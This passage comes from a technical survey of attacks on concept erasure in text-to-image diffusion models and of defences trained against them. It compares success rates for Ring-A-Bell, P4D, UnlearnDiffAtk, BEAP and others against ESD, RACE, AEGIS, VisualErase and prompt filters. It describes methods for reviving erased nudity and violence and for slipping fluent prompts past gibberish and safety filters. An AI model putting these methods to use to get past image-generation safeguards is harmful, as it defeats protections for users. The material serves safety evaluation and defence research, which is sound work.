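| Safeguard | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Any of three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.63% | 93.68% | 97.89% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 35.79% | 55.79% |
| SLD-MAX | 2.11% | 42.11% | 57.89% |
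| SLD-STRONG | 12.63% | 61.05% | 86.32% |
| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 34.74% | 49.47% |
| Ablating Concepts | 58.95% | 89.47% | 96.84% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 68.42% | 94.74% |

The attack also raised the rate on the unprotected model (first row) by 41 percentage points, so some of its effect comes from requesting the content more strongly than the original prompts did. Adding the built-in safety checker lowered the single-version rate on ESD to 9.47%.

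For violence, which was tested on 250 other prompts, the rate rose from 28% to 80% with a negative prompt but only from 16% to 19.2% with SLD-MAX.

Hosted services were harder to attack. Producing nudity took an average of 36.75 token changes to the prompt on Midjourney and 44.5 on DALL·E 2, compared with 1.33 on a service running SDXL. Producing violence on Midjourney took an average of 5.25. These figures come from tests in September 2023 and don't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

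### The same objective with and without gradients

Ring-A-Bell's objective depends only on the text encoder, whose weights are public, so an attacker could also minimise it with gradients. Ring-A-Bell tested this by replacing its genetic algorithm with PEZ, the gradient method that rounds to the nearest token. This is a rare comparison that changes only the search method and keeps the objective the same.

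For nudity, the genetic algorithm did better than PEZ against ESD (35.79% versus 11.58%) and all three SLD settings. PEZ did better against the negative prompt (56.84% versus 34.74%), Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not. For violence, the genetic algorithm did better against all seven safeguards and on the unprotected model, often by a wide margin.

Gradients therefore gave no general advantage here. PEZ is known to drift away from good prompts, while a genetic algorithm can keep its best candidates. The study also doesn't report whether the two methods were given equal computation.

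A comparison with P4D is harder to interpret. With 16 tokens and a judge that counts only explicit nudity, P4D-N succeeded on 21.05% of prompts against ESD, compared with 35.79% for Ring-A-Bell. With a more lenient judge, P4D-N's rate rose to 66.31%. (The row labels in the paper's table appear to be swapped, and these figures follow its text.)

Ring-A-Bell's figures under the lenient judge are identical to the three-version results in the table above, which came from the strict judge, so that half of the comparison is unreliable. The change in P4D's rate still shows that the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack.

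### Inside access to a component

SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell are black-box attacks in the sense that neither reads the target's noise predictor, but both use a public text encoder as a surrogate. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder is public, so an attacker targeting that model has access to one of its internal components. For DALL·E 2, whose encoder is closed, SneakyPrompt has to assume that a public CLIP model represents text similarly.

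| Attack | Weights the attacker needs | Gradients through them | Queries to the target during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Protected and unprotected models | Yes | Runs its own copy |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Erased model | Yes | Runs its own copy |
| MMA-Diffusion, text half | Public text encoder | Yes | None |
| Ring-A-Bell | Public text encoder | No | None |
| SneakyPrompt | Public CLIP model | No | Up to 60 in the test above |
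| BEAP | Public text encoder (optional) | No | Up to 100 |

MMA-Diffusion is usually classed as white-box and Ring-A-Bell as black-box, but both need the same text encoder weights and neither queries the target model while searching. They differ in that MMA-Diffusion uses the encoder's gradients, while Ring-A-Bell uses only its outputs. Prompts found by a white-box attack can also transfer to a black-box model, as P4D's sometimes did to Midjourney.

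### A direct comparison: M-ErasureBench

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks with and without access to the erased model to measure what that access adds. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler adds small trained layers to the model and includes adversarial prompts in its training. They then used an object detector to check for the erased class in 150 images per class.

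In this "black-box" setting, the attacker prepares the input on the original, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then uses it on the erased model. The inputs are learned word vectors and recovered starting noise, both described in the previous section. The table gives the share of images that contained the erased object.

| Input | Prepared on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | – | 26.47% | 18.47% | 15.00% |
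| Ring-A-Bell prompt | Text encoder | 66.72% | 36.93% | 14.79% |
| Learned vector | Erased model | 91.07% | 90.40% | 56.00% |
| Learned vector | Original model | 41.20% | 35.67% | 12.40% |
| Learned vector, altered pictures | Original model | 74.00% | 54.20% | 15.07% |
| Recovered noise, prompt "image" | Erased model | 70.67% | 74.67% | 77.27% |
| Recovered noise, prompt "image" | Original model | 40.67% | 58.87% | 44.80% |
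| Recovered noise, empty prompt | Erased model | 92.87% | 94.93% | 94.40% |
| Recovered noise, empty prompt | Original model | 57.33% | 95.20% | 79.00% |

On ESD, learned vectors scored 91.07% in the white-box setting and 41.20% in the black-box setting. Recovered noise with the prompt "image" scored 70.67% in the white-box setting and 40.67% in the black-box setting. Access to the erased model thus added about 50 percentage points with learned vectors and 30 with recovered noise and this prompt.

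The results behind these averages vary widely by class. In Weng and colleagues' results for ESD, replacing the ordinary name with a vector learned on the original model raised the rate for ships from 32% to 86.67% but barely changed it for horses (18.67% with the name and 18% with the vector).

Adding faint random noise to the example pictures before learning the vector is an easy way to close part of the gap for learned vectors. When Weng and colleagues did this, the rate on ESD rose from 41.20% to 74.00%, but the rate on Receler hardly changed. They think the noise makes the vector drift in meaning, which fits the earlier suggestion that vectors learned on the original model end up too close to the concept's name.

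With an empty prompt, attacks on UCE gave nearly the same result whether the attacker used the target model or a surrogate. This is probably because UCE changes only the matrices that process text, so the edited model and the original behave almost alike when the prompt is empty.

A less similar surrogate sometimes works better. When Weng and colleagues recovered the noise with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead, the rate rose from 57.33% to 89.93% for ESD and from 79.00% to 90.47% for Receler. They conclude that the mismatch consistently helps the attack, but the rate fell from 95.20% to 78.07% for UCE.

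Even the black-box results assume that the attacker can insert a vector or starting noise into the erased model, which an ordinary text box doesn't allow. The results that use recovered noise also call for caution because, as TINA+ points out, such noise may carry much of the picture itself.

### Starting from a substitute shape

*Whispers in the Noise* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later attack, ConceptAgent, as a black-box method. The attacker gives the erased model a rough shape to start from, and needs neither a copy of the model nor a recovered noise pattern.

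The idea depends on when the text influences generation. Sun and colleagues ran the first steps on the original model with a prompt for the concept, then removed the text. The concept still appeared because the partly formed image already contained it. When the erased model ran the first steps and the original model took over, the concept did not return. They infer that erasure works mostly in the early steps, when the latent is nearly pure noise and the text has the most influence.

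To recover a church, the attack might prompt the erased model for something with a similar outline that it can still generate, such as a barn with a tower. A segmentation model cuts out the silhouette, and the attack fills it with colours typical of a church. The attack then encodes the result, adds noise up to an intermediate step and has the erased model denoise it, using a prompt that describes materials and textures. Other agents in the system add a background and select the best results.

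Sun and colleagues support the method with a theorem about denoising paths. Different latents can lead to the same later latent, so a path that starts from a barn may merge with one that leads to a church. This makes recovery possible in principle but doesn't guarantee that every erased concept has a useful substitute. The attacker also supplies the outline and colours, so a recovered church is weaker evidence of what the model retains than one generated from text and random noise.

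The method uses no weights or gradients, but it requires control over the starting point of generation. This is more than black-box access in the narrow sense, where a user only types a prompt and sees the picture. An editing service that adds noise to an uploaded picture before redrawing it would give an attacker similar control.

### BEAP: a language model as the searcher

BEAP, described in *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), needs access only to the model's text input. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rewrites a prompt without its main subject words. It might describe a church by its steeple, bells and pointed windows. Each round produces ten versions, and the concept-erased model generates an image from each.

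Three automatic judges then score the pictures on whether they contain the concept, how well they match the original prompt, and their visual quality. The language model receives the scores of a few good candidates and writes ten more versions. The search ends when one picture passes all three thresholds or after ten rounds, so it generates at most 100 images per prompt.

The attack also gives the language model 20 words related to the concept. It finds them by computing a concept direction, much as Ring-A-Bell does, and ranking ordinary English words by how closely they align with it. In the main tests, the attack used the same CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the attacker obtains it separately. Sharing an encoder seems to matter little, since a different CLIP encoder worked about as well, and removing the word list entirely lowered the average success rate only from 97.8%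 to 94.6%.

The main test used the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity scores and five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of these methods, MACE and SPM, add small sets of trained weights to the model. A classifier that was not used to guide BEAP's search judged the images.

| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% | 99% |
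| ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% | 95% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% | 97% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% | 99% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% | 99% |
| Average | 27.2% | 42.0% | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The unmodified model scored 50% on the same prompts, so by this judge ESD and SPM had removed very little before the attack. BEAP's 95% and 99% on those copies far exceed what the unmodified model scored with the original wording, so the attack must partly be finding more effective prompts. Running BEAP on the unmodified model would have shown how much of its success is related to erasure. The results on UCE and MACE are more informative because those edits had clearly suppressed what the original prompts produced.

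A small test with golf balls avoids some of these problems. Without an attack, the Receler copy drew no golf balls from 50 prompts. Ring-A-Bell brought them back for 8% of the prompts and BEAP for 92%. The UCE copy still drew golf balls 88% of the time without an attack, so it was a poor test of any attack. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not run UnlearnDiffAtk on golf balls.

BEAP's prompts are more readable than Ring-A-Bell's. An automatic detector classed 26% of BEAP's prompts as gibberish, compared with 100% of Ring-A-Bell's and 51% of the original I2P prompts, many of which are lists of keywords. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe BEAP's prompts as undetectable to safety filters, but they tested only for gibberish and fluency, with the safety filters switched off. A filter that assesses meaning, like the language model that caught most of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, might still recognise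 prohibited content in a fluent prompt.

### Were the budgets equal?

UnlearnDiffAtk and BEAP were tested on the same prompts with the same final judge, but their budgets may not have been equal. BEAP could generate up to 100 images per prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't give the number of steps for UnlearnDiffAtk, and they say its steps are not directly comparable with BEAP's rounds.

The budget makes a large difference. Halving the number of versions per round to five cut BEAP's success on UCE from 95% to 63% in a separate test, close to UnlearnDiffAtk's 60%. Raising the number to 15 also lowered success, to 77%. This is odd, because more attempts should help a search, and it suggests that the results are sensitive to the set-up.

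The reported average of 32.1 queries appears to be calculated as if each search ended at the first image that the separate classifier flags, but BEAP's search doesn't use that classifier and would continue. If success also requires good image quality and a close match to the prompt, the published figures imply about 87 queries per prompt. Average success by this measure was 53.2% for BEAP and 18.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The two added criteria also favour BEAP, because its search optimised scores for both and UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised neither.

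It is also unclear how much the feedback contributed. On SPM, successful searches took 1.71 rounds on average, so at least 29% of them must have ended in the first round, before the language model had received any scores. A useful control would be to generate 100 rewritten prompts without feedback. The random-text control for UnlearnDiffAtk, described earlier, shows how much repeated attempts alone can achieve.

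### How less access can win

Someone who has a model's weights can also run any black-box attack on their own copy, so the best attack available with the weights is at least as strong as the best one available without them. If BEAP beats UnlearnDiffAtk, it does so because of differences in the two methods and their budgets, and the 56.2% figure is not an upper limit on what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

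UnlearnDiffAtk changes only a few tokens in front of the original prompt, so its search space is smaller than that of BEAP, which can rewrite the whole sentence. Gradients can guide the choice between nearby tokens but won't lead to an entirely different description of a church. A language model can write one in a single step because it has learned which words describe similar things.

UnlearnDiffAtk and BEAP also optimise different quantities. UnlearnDiffAtk lowers the denoising error on a target picture, which is only a proxy for producing the concept, whereas BEAP scores finished pictures. *JANUS* (2026) criticises many earlier attacks for optimising proxies and instead rewards prompts for their final result, after the image model and its safety filters have run. The attack adjusts the mixture of two groups of prompts and needs no gradients from the target. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large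 Turbo, its success rate was 43.15%, compared with 25.30% for the best earlier method.

White-box attacks could adopt both features by starting from prompts written by a language model and judging candidates by the finished images. They could use gradients to refine the most promising candidates.

### Cost and the meaning of a failed attack

Attacks that use gradients take considerable computing time. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), UnlearnDiffAtk needed about 400 backward passes per test case and took about 1.2 hours per combination of concept and erased model on an A100 data-centre GPU. Learning a vector by Concept Inversion took about 1.1 hours per combination, but each image after that needed only one ordinary generation. An added-noise probe, which needs no gradients, took about 14 minutes per combination.

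A black-box search depends more on what a service charges and how many requests it allows. BEAP's limit of 100 images is modest on a local machine, but a provider could notice 100 variations of the same request and block the account. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not model such limits.

| | White-box attack | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of the protected model, and sometimes of an unprotected one | Prompts and returned images, often with a public encoder as a surrogate |
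| What guides the search | Gradients of a loss, such as the denoising error | Scores for finished images, filter decisions or distances in a public encoder |
| Typical cost | About 20 to 45 minutes of computing per prompt for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk | Up to 60 or 100 queries per prompt, or none during the search for Ring-A-Bell |
| Readability | Usually gibberish, sometimes attached to a readable prompt | From gibberish (Ring-A-Bell) to ordinary sentences (BEAP) |
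| What it can attack | Any component whose weights the tester has | A complete hosted system, including unknown filters |
| What a failure tells the tester | This search found nothing, and the tester can examine why | This search found nothing, and the cause may be hidden |

The last row matters most to someone testing a safeguard. If a white-box search fails to bring back a church, the tester can check whether the loss fell. If it did not, the optimiser may have been stuck, and a different starting point or a learned vector might work. If the loss fell but no church appeared, the loss was a poor guide to whether the search would succeed. The tester can also switch off one safeguard at a time, as Chin and colleagues did with SLD.

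Repeated failures against a hosted service can have many causes. A filter may have blocked the prompt, a checker may have blocked a finished picture of a church, or the model may not have drawn one. The surrogate may have been too different from the target, or the search may have stopped a few queries too soon. If the service returns the same refusal for every blocked request, the tester can't tell whether the model can still draw the church.

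## Defences trained against white-box attacks

When an attack finds a prompt that makes a model generate a concept it was trained to erase, such as churches, the developer can train the model to block that prompt, but the next attack may find another. Adversarial training therefore runs the attack during erasure. It alternates between an inner search for the input that best revives the concept in the current model and an outer update that changes the weights so that this input stops working.

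### RACE: blocking the neighbourhood of a word

The main obstacle was computing time. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk take roughly half an hour per prompt, and adversarial training needs a new attack at every update. Kim, Min and Yang, in *R.A.C.E*, presented at the ECCV conference in 2024, avoid the search for tokens. Their method, RACE, shifts the encoding c of the concept's name by a small vector δ:

minimise over δ: ‖ε − ε_θ′(z_t, c + δ, t)‖², with every entry of δ between −b and b

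This is the denoising error that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises, but the input need not correspond to a real prompt. The attack also works at one noise level at a time instead of sampling many. With a bound b of 0.1 and steps of 0.025, an entry that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. Kim and colleagues used this attack on an ESD model with nudity erased and recovered the content, even when the attack was confined to a single noise level.

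The outer update trains the model on the shifted encoding:

ε_θ′(z_t, c + δ, t) ← ε_θ(z_t, t) − η [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

The right-hand side is ESD's usual target and uses the unshifted c. Shifting c there too made the images worse, raising the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 25.16 to 33.12. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

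The table compares ESD with and without RACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erased content | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 58% → 26% | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 |
| Parachutes | 48% → 24% | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 |
| Golf balls | 16% → 10% | 16% → 6% | 20.64 → 25.38 |
| Van Gogh's style | 26% → 0% | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 |
| Nudity | 75% → 49% | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
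| Violence | 84% → 75% | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 |
| Illegal activity | 89% → 85% | 85% → 80% | 21.50 → 24.87 |

The RACE paper's abstract reports a "30% reduction" in attack success for nudity, meaning percentage points. The rate fell from 80% to 47%, a drop of 33 points, or 41% of the original rate. RACE lowered attack success much less for violence and illegal activity, probably because these categories cover many unrelated scenes and a small region around one phrase includes few of them.

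Erasing related words along with the main one helped little. For nudity, adding three synonyms lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by one more percentage point, to 46%, and worsened FID to 30.97. Penalising changes to the weights improved FID slightly, to 24.42, but raised the attack's success rate to 62%.

### Variations on the recipe

Later methods differ in the part of the model they change and in how they search for weaknesses.

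| Method | Part changed | Inner search | How often the search runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Noise predictor | Small shift of the concept's encoding | At every update |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Adversarial prompt | At every update |
| RECE | Cross-attention matrices | Embeddings that still revive the concept | In rounds, each followed by an exact edit |
| STEREO | Noise predictor | Word vectors learned by textual inversion | In rounds, before a final erasure |
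| Dark Miner | Small adapters in the attention layers | Vectors learned from pictures | Until a new vector no longer revives the concept |

AdvUnlearn protects the edited model's other abilities by training it to match the original model on unrelated prompts. AdvUnlearn's repeated search for attacks makes training slow. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that 1,000 updates with 30 attack steps each took 31.2 hours, compared with one hour for ESD on the same graphics card. With one attack step per update, AdvUnlearn took 5.4 hours.

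The choice of component seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the noise predictor, for a fair comparison with other methods, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches for 58% of prompts. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, report only 6%, presumably for the usual text-encoder version. But that version leaves the noise predictor unchanged, so attacks that depend less on ordinary prompts succeed more often. *VisualErase* reports that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn 2% of the time, compared with 44% for a learned word vector and 68% for TINA+, which uses no text.

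RECE is much faster because it repeats UCE's exact calculation, which already includes a list of concepts to preserve. Yin and colleagues report that it trains in under a minute. However, P4D succeeded against RECE 46% of the time on churches, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 54% of the time.

STEREO's search is more extensive. In the run that *VisualErase* timed, each of two rounds used 200 updates to erase the concept and 3,000 to learn a vector that revived it. A final 200 updates completed the erasure. This makes STEREO resistant to learned vectors, which recovered Van Gogh's style only 4% of the time. Lu and colleagues' completion probe showed that RECE and STEREO both do worse when the tester supplies a half-formed picture.

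Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, give a reason for repeating the search. The overall probability that a model draws a church is an average over all the prompts it might receive, so it can't exceed the probability for the worst prompt:

P(church) = Σ_c P(c) P(church | c) ≤ max_c P(church | c)

Lowering the maximum lowers this ceiling. But once the worst prompt stops working, another takes its place, so Dark Miner has to search again. Each loop has three stages:

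1. Mining learns a vector from three pictures of the concept, using the denoising loss.
2. Verifying generates an image from this vector and uses CLIP to check whether it differs from an ordinary photo in the same way that the concept pictures do. If it doesn't, training ends.
3. Circumventing trains the adapters so that the vector has the same effect as the prompt "a photo".

The method also keeps earlier vectors and sometimes trains on them again. Without them, erasing nudity took 65 loops instead of 48. To protect other abilities, the method makes the edited model match the original for "a photo", for the mined vector multiplied by zero, and for the mined vector with its sign reversed. The reversed vector changes with every loop, so it covers more varied content. In tests, it was the most useful of the three, although erasure was stronger without it.

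The bound holds only for the true worst prompt, and the mining stage may not find it. In tests on churches, Concept Inversion, which also learns vectors from pictures, succeeded 29% of the time against Dark Miner and at least 80% of the time against the other methods tested. P4D succeeded against Dark Miner 49% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk had a reported success rate of 0%, although ordinary prompts produced churches in 26% of images. An attack that keeps the original wording should not do so much worse than no attack, so the test may have been faulty.

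### Covering the whole concept

Two newer defences are based on the idea that earlier training covered each concept too narrowly. For example, someone who wants a picture of a church can also ask for a chapel, a cathedral or a steeple.

Yin and colleagues compared the inputs that several defences train on with 200 ordinary prompts for the same concept, and found that the training inputs were far from the centre of those prompts. They argue that training on inputs closer to the centre leads to better erasure. Their results for the concept "church" support this only weakly. The inputs for RACE and Receler were almost equally far from the centre, yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time against RACE and 6% against Receler.

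Their method, S-GRACE, starts the inner search from related terms that a language model supplies. The search lowers the denoising error while keeping the result close to the target prompt's encoding. The outer update changes only the text encoder. With τ as the original encoder, τ′ as the edited one, e as the adversarial input, p as the target prompt and u as an unrelated prompt, it minimises

‖τ′(e) − τ(e)‖² − λ₁ ‖τ′(e) − τ(p)‖² + λ₂ ‖τ′(u) − τ(u)‖²

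The first term stops the adversarial input from moving too far, the second pushes it away from "church", and the third keeps unrelated prompts in place. The whole procedure uses 32 adversarial inputs and takes about four minutes. In the table, the first percentage in each cell is for ESD and the second is for S-GRACE. The FID column starts from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erased content | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
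|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 58% → 2% | 68% → 4% | 30% → 0% | 14.05 → 15.97 |
| Parachutes | 48% → 4% | 60% → 0% | 8% → 0% | 14.05 → 15.79 |
| Van Gogh's style | 26% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 14.05 → 13.87 |
| Nudity | 75% → 15% | 80% → 13% | 26% → 6% | 14.05 → 15.01 |
| Violence | 84% → 39% | 79% → 38% | 88% → 7% | 14.05 → 16.00 |
| Illegal activity | 89% → 66% | 85% → 73% | – | 14.05 → 17.28 |

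The improvement over ESD is large, but the lead over other trained defences is sometimes small. On churches, the three attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 6%, 6% and 8% of the 50 prompts, a difference of one to four prompts, and AdvUnlearn had a better FID of 14.94.

AEGIS, presented at ICLR 2026, changes the noise predictor instead. Li and colleagues noticed that when ESD erased nudity, the model's predictions shifted for the erased word and its closest synonym but hardly moved for three looser ones. They therefore add a second inner search, for a better target. With c as the encoding of "church", this search looks for an encoding c′ that minimises

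‖ε_θ(z_t, c′, t) − ε_θ′(z_t, c, t)‖² + ‖ε_θ(z_t, c′, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

In effect, c′ should make the original model's prediction fall midway between the edited and original models' predictions for "church". Training then uses c′ in place of c in ESD's target formula and applies this target to an adversarial prompt, as in AdvUnlearn. Li and colleagues interpret c′ as the centre of the whole concept. This remains a hypothesis, because the formula contains no synonyms, but adding the new target to plain ESD lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 76% to 26%.

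To protect the model's other abilities, AEGIS limits how far the weights move from their original values. Suppose two weights have already moved by (2, 0), and the next erasure step would add (1, 1). The first number continues the earlier movement, so AEGIS gradually reduces it as training proceeds. At full strength, the step becomes (0, 1). The method needs no set of unrelated prompts or pictures.

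The next table uses the same layout as the one for S-GRACE.

| Model and erased content | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, churches | 70% → 28% | 60% → 6% | 58% → 8% | 16.70 → 19.06 |
| SD 1.4, Van Gogh's style | 62% → 36% | 36% → 12% | 42% → 10% | 16.70 → 17.25 |
| SD 1.4, nudity | 88% → 12% | 73% → 8% | 70% → 4% | 16.70 → 17.43 |
| SD 2.1, churches | 84% → 34% | 76% → 16% | 70% → 24% | 16.15 → 16.69 |
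| SD 2.1, Van Gogh's style | 70% → 40% | 52% → 28% | 58% → 22% | 16.15 → 16.68 |
| SD 2.1, nudity | 82% → 36% | 74% → 27% | 41% → 13% | 16.15 → 17.08 |

AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Li and colleagues attribute to that version's different text encoder and training data. A defence tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore work less well on another model.

AEGIS's ranking against its rivals is less certain. Li and colleagues report that P4D recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO 48% of the time, while Yin and colleagues and *VisualErase* both report 0%. In the same AEGIS results, Receler has the same P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rates as ESD, and two other pairs of methods also match on both attacks, so some entries may have been copied by mistake.

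### VisualErase: changing where the denoising leads

All the defences so far train the model's response to some text input. *VisualErase*, from October 2026, instead trains on pairs of pictures. One shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy that removes it but keeps the scene. For Van Gogh's style, the edited copy is a realistic version of the same painting.

Training adds noise to the first picture and teaches the model to denoise it into the second. If z_ref is the latent of the edited copy, the noise prediction that leads there is

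(z_t − √a · z_ref) / √(1 − a)

This is the clean-latent formula from P4D, solved for the noise. In the earlier one-number example, z_t was 1.1 and a was 0.64. If the edited copy has the value 0.25, the new target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.6 = 1.5, whereas the noise added was 0.5.

The model learns this target twice, once with the picture's caption and once with an empty prompt. Another loss keeps its predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's. The table gives success rates for Van Gogh's style on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

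| Attack | Unedited model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 40% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 90% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| P4D | 94% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 96% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Concept Inversion | 60% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| TINA+ | 76% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
| FID | 14.0 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 14.7 |

Most of the resistance to TINA+ comes from the empty-prompt training. TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time when the model was trained with only the captioned half, compared with 2% with only the empty-prompt half. Removing the loss on the edited copies worsened image quality, raising FID to 22.0.

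For Taylor Swift's face, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. Against ESD, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk each succeeded 98% of the time, and TINA+ succeeded 96% of the time. FID was 13.8, slightly better than the unedited model's 14.0.

The results for nudity depend heavily on the test used to detect it. *VisualErase* uses a stricter test that combines NudeNet with a vision-language model and counts an image only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy.

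| Attack, nudity | ESD, strict judge | VisualErase, strict judge | ESD, NudeNet | VisualErase, NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 3.5% | 0% | 69.0% | 26.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 5.6% | 0% | 76.1% | 30.5% |
| TINA+ | 39.0% | 0% | 86.4% | 19.5% |

Some of NudeNet's detections were clearly false positives, such as blurred areas, armour and puppets. But the strict judge missed 4 of the 19 explicit images in the set used to choose its thresholds, so it may undercount successful attacks. When measured with NudeNet, AdvUnlearn and STEREO resisted P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk slightly better than VisualErase did, although TINA+ defeated those two defences more than 90% of the time. FID for the nudity model rose from 14.0 to 15.5.

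There are few results for objects. The study shows example images for tench but gives no success rates, because the classifier often mistook other fish and fishing scenes for tench. The study did not test churches.

### Were the attacks adapted?

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk run a new search on each defended model, so they are a harder test than reusing old prompts. But none of these studies reports an attack designed specifically to beat its own defence. Li and colleagues, for example, kept the usual three or five added tokens and 40 search steps.

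Testing a defence with reused attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. For example, AdvUnlearn resisted UnlearnDiffAtk well but not RECORD, and most of the image-classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues examined failed against attacks adapted to them.

An attack adapted to RACE could look for encodings outside the small region that RACE covers. Such encodings may not be rare, since RECORD's successful prompts were far from ordinary requests. S-GRACE leaves the noise predictor unchanged, so anyone with the weights could undo the defence without a search by restoring the original text encoder, which is public. Yin and colleagues showed that encoders are easy to exchange by moving their edited one to three related models, where UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity rose from 13% to between 23% and 44%.

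TINA+ is the closest thing to an adapted attack on VisualErase, and the same group developed both. However, VisualErase trains the empty-prompt prediction that TINA+ uses, so it is expected to do well against TINA+. A more independent test could recover the noise with a neutral prompt such as "image", or have the original model start a picture and the VisualErase model finish it.

Meng and colleagues ran several attacks on each nudity prompt and kept the best result. This combination succeeded 28% of the time against Dark Miner and 76% against Ablating Concepts. It covers more weaknesses than any single attack, but all the attacks in it were existing methods.

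### What robustness costs

A defence can reach a very low attack success rate by severely degrading the model's image quality. In Li and colleagues' church test, ScissorHands and AEGIS both had a 6% attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk, but ScissorHands had an FID of 68.02, compared with 19.06 for AEGIS (lower is better). When Yin and colleagues removed the protective terms from S-GRACE, attack success fell to 0% for churches, nudity and Van Gogh's style, but FID rose above 87 in every case.

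FID values are comparable only within a study. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored about 14 in the study by Yin and colleagues, 16.7 in Li and colleagues' and 21.1 in Meng and colleagues'. The scores differ partly because FID tends to be higher when researchers generate fewer images.

A good FID can also hide damage to particular concepts, because it summarises images from thousands of everyday captions. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on other objects directly and found that adding RACE to ESD lowered it from 57% to 53% when the erased concept was churches, and from 57% to 41% when it was parachutes. No paper on the newer defences reports similar measurements for concepts close to churches, such as castles or town halls, where a broader erasure might do the most harm.

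### Filters for adversarial prompts

A service can also leave the image model unchanged and train a separate classifier to reject unsafe prompts. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models, the largest with 125 million parameters, on about 250,000 safe and unsafe texts. They then tested the models on a mix of MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts and harmless prompts written by another language model.

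The ten versions of DiffGuard missed between 0% and 10% of the adversarial prompts and wrongly blocked between 0% and 52% of the harmless ones. Much of the difference came from text cleaning, such as removing punctuation and numbers. Two versions without it blocked about half the harmless prompts. The largest model, trained on cleaned text, missed no adversarial prompts and wrongly blocked 4% to 5% of the harmless ones. On a separate collection that included prompts from online galleries, the same model wrongly blocked 10% to 13%.

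The MMA-Diffusion test is easier than it looks because the adversarial prompts were garbled and the harmless ones were fluent. A classifier could do well just by detecting garbled text. Including garbled harmless prompts would have shown whether DiffGuard recognises unsafe meaning or only strange text. MMA-Diffusion had also optimised its prompts to avoid a word list, not to fool DiffGuard. An attacker with the classifier's weights could include its score in the prompt search.

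Some filters look for strange text on purpose. A common measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log P(w_i | earlier tokens))

A prompt's perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.001. A perplexity filter might reject the second prompt, but ordinary prompts can look just as strange. The gibberish detector in the BEAP study flagged real users' prompts about twice as often as BEAP's prompts.

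Readable attacks avoid this kind of check. The same detector flagged only 26% of BEAP's prompts, a smaller share than it flagged of the users' own prompts. A filter that assesses meaning might still catch them, but El Khader and colleagues did not test DiffGuard on readable attacks. All these filters protect only services whose operators run them on every request. Someone who downloads the image model can leave the filter out.

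## What the attacks imply for safety evaluation

Published attack success rates are not a reliable way for a developer to compare how often two erased models still produce the erased content. The rates often include cases where a model produces that content without any attack, and the same attack on the same erasure method can have very different success rates in different studies.

### Correcting for the no-attack rate

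Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on 142 nudity prompts. The ESD model failed on 29 of them (20.42%) with the original wording and on 108 (76.05%) under attack. Their attack success rate counts both the prompts that fail anyway and the prompts that the attack breaks, so the 29 appear in both figures. The attack itself broke 108 − 29 = 79 of the 113 prompts that had held, or 70%. With N as the no-attack rate and A as the attack success rate, the general formula is

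share of holding prompts that the attack breaks = (A − N) / (1 − N)

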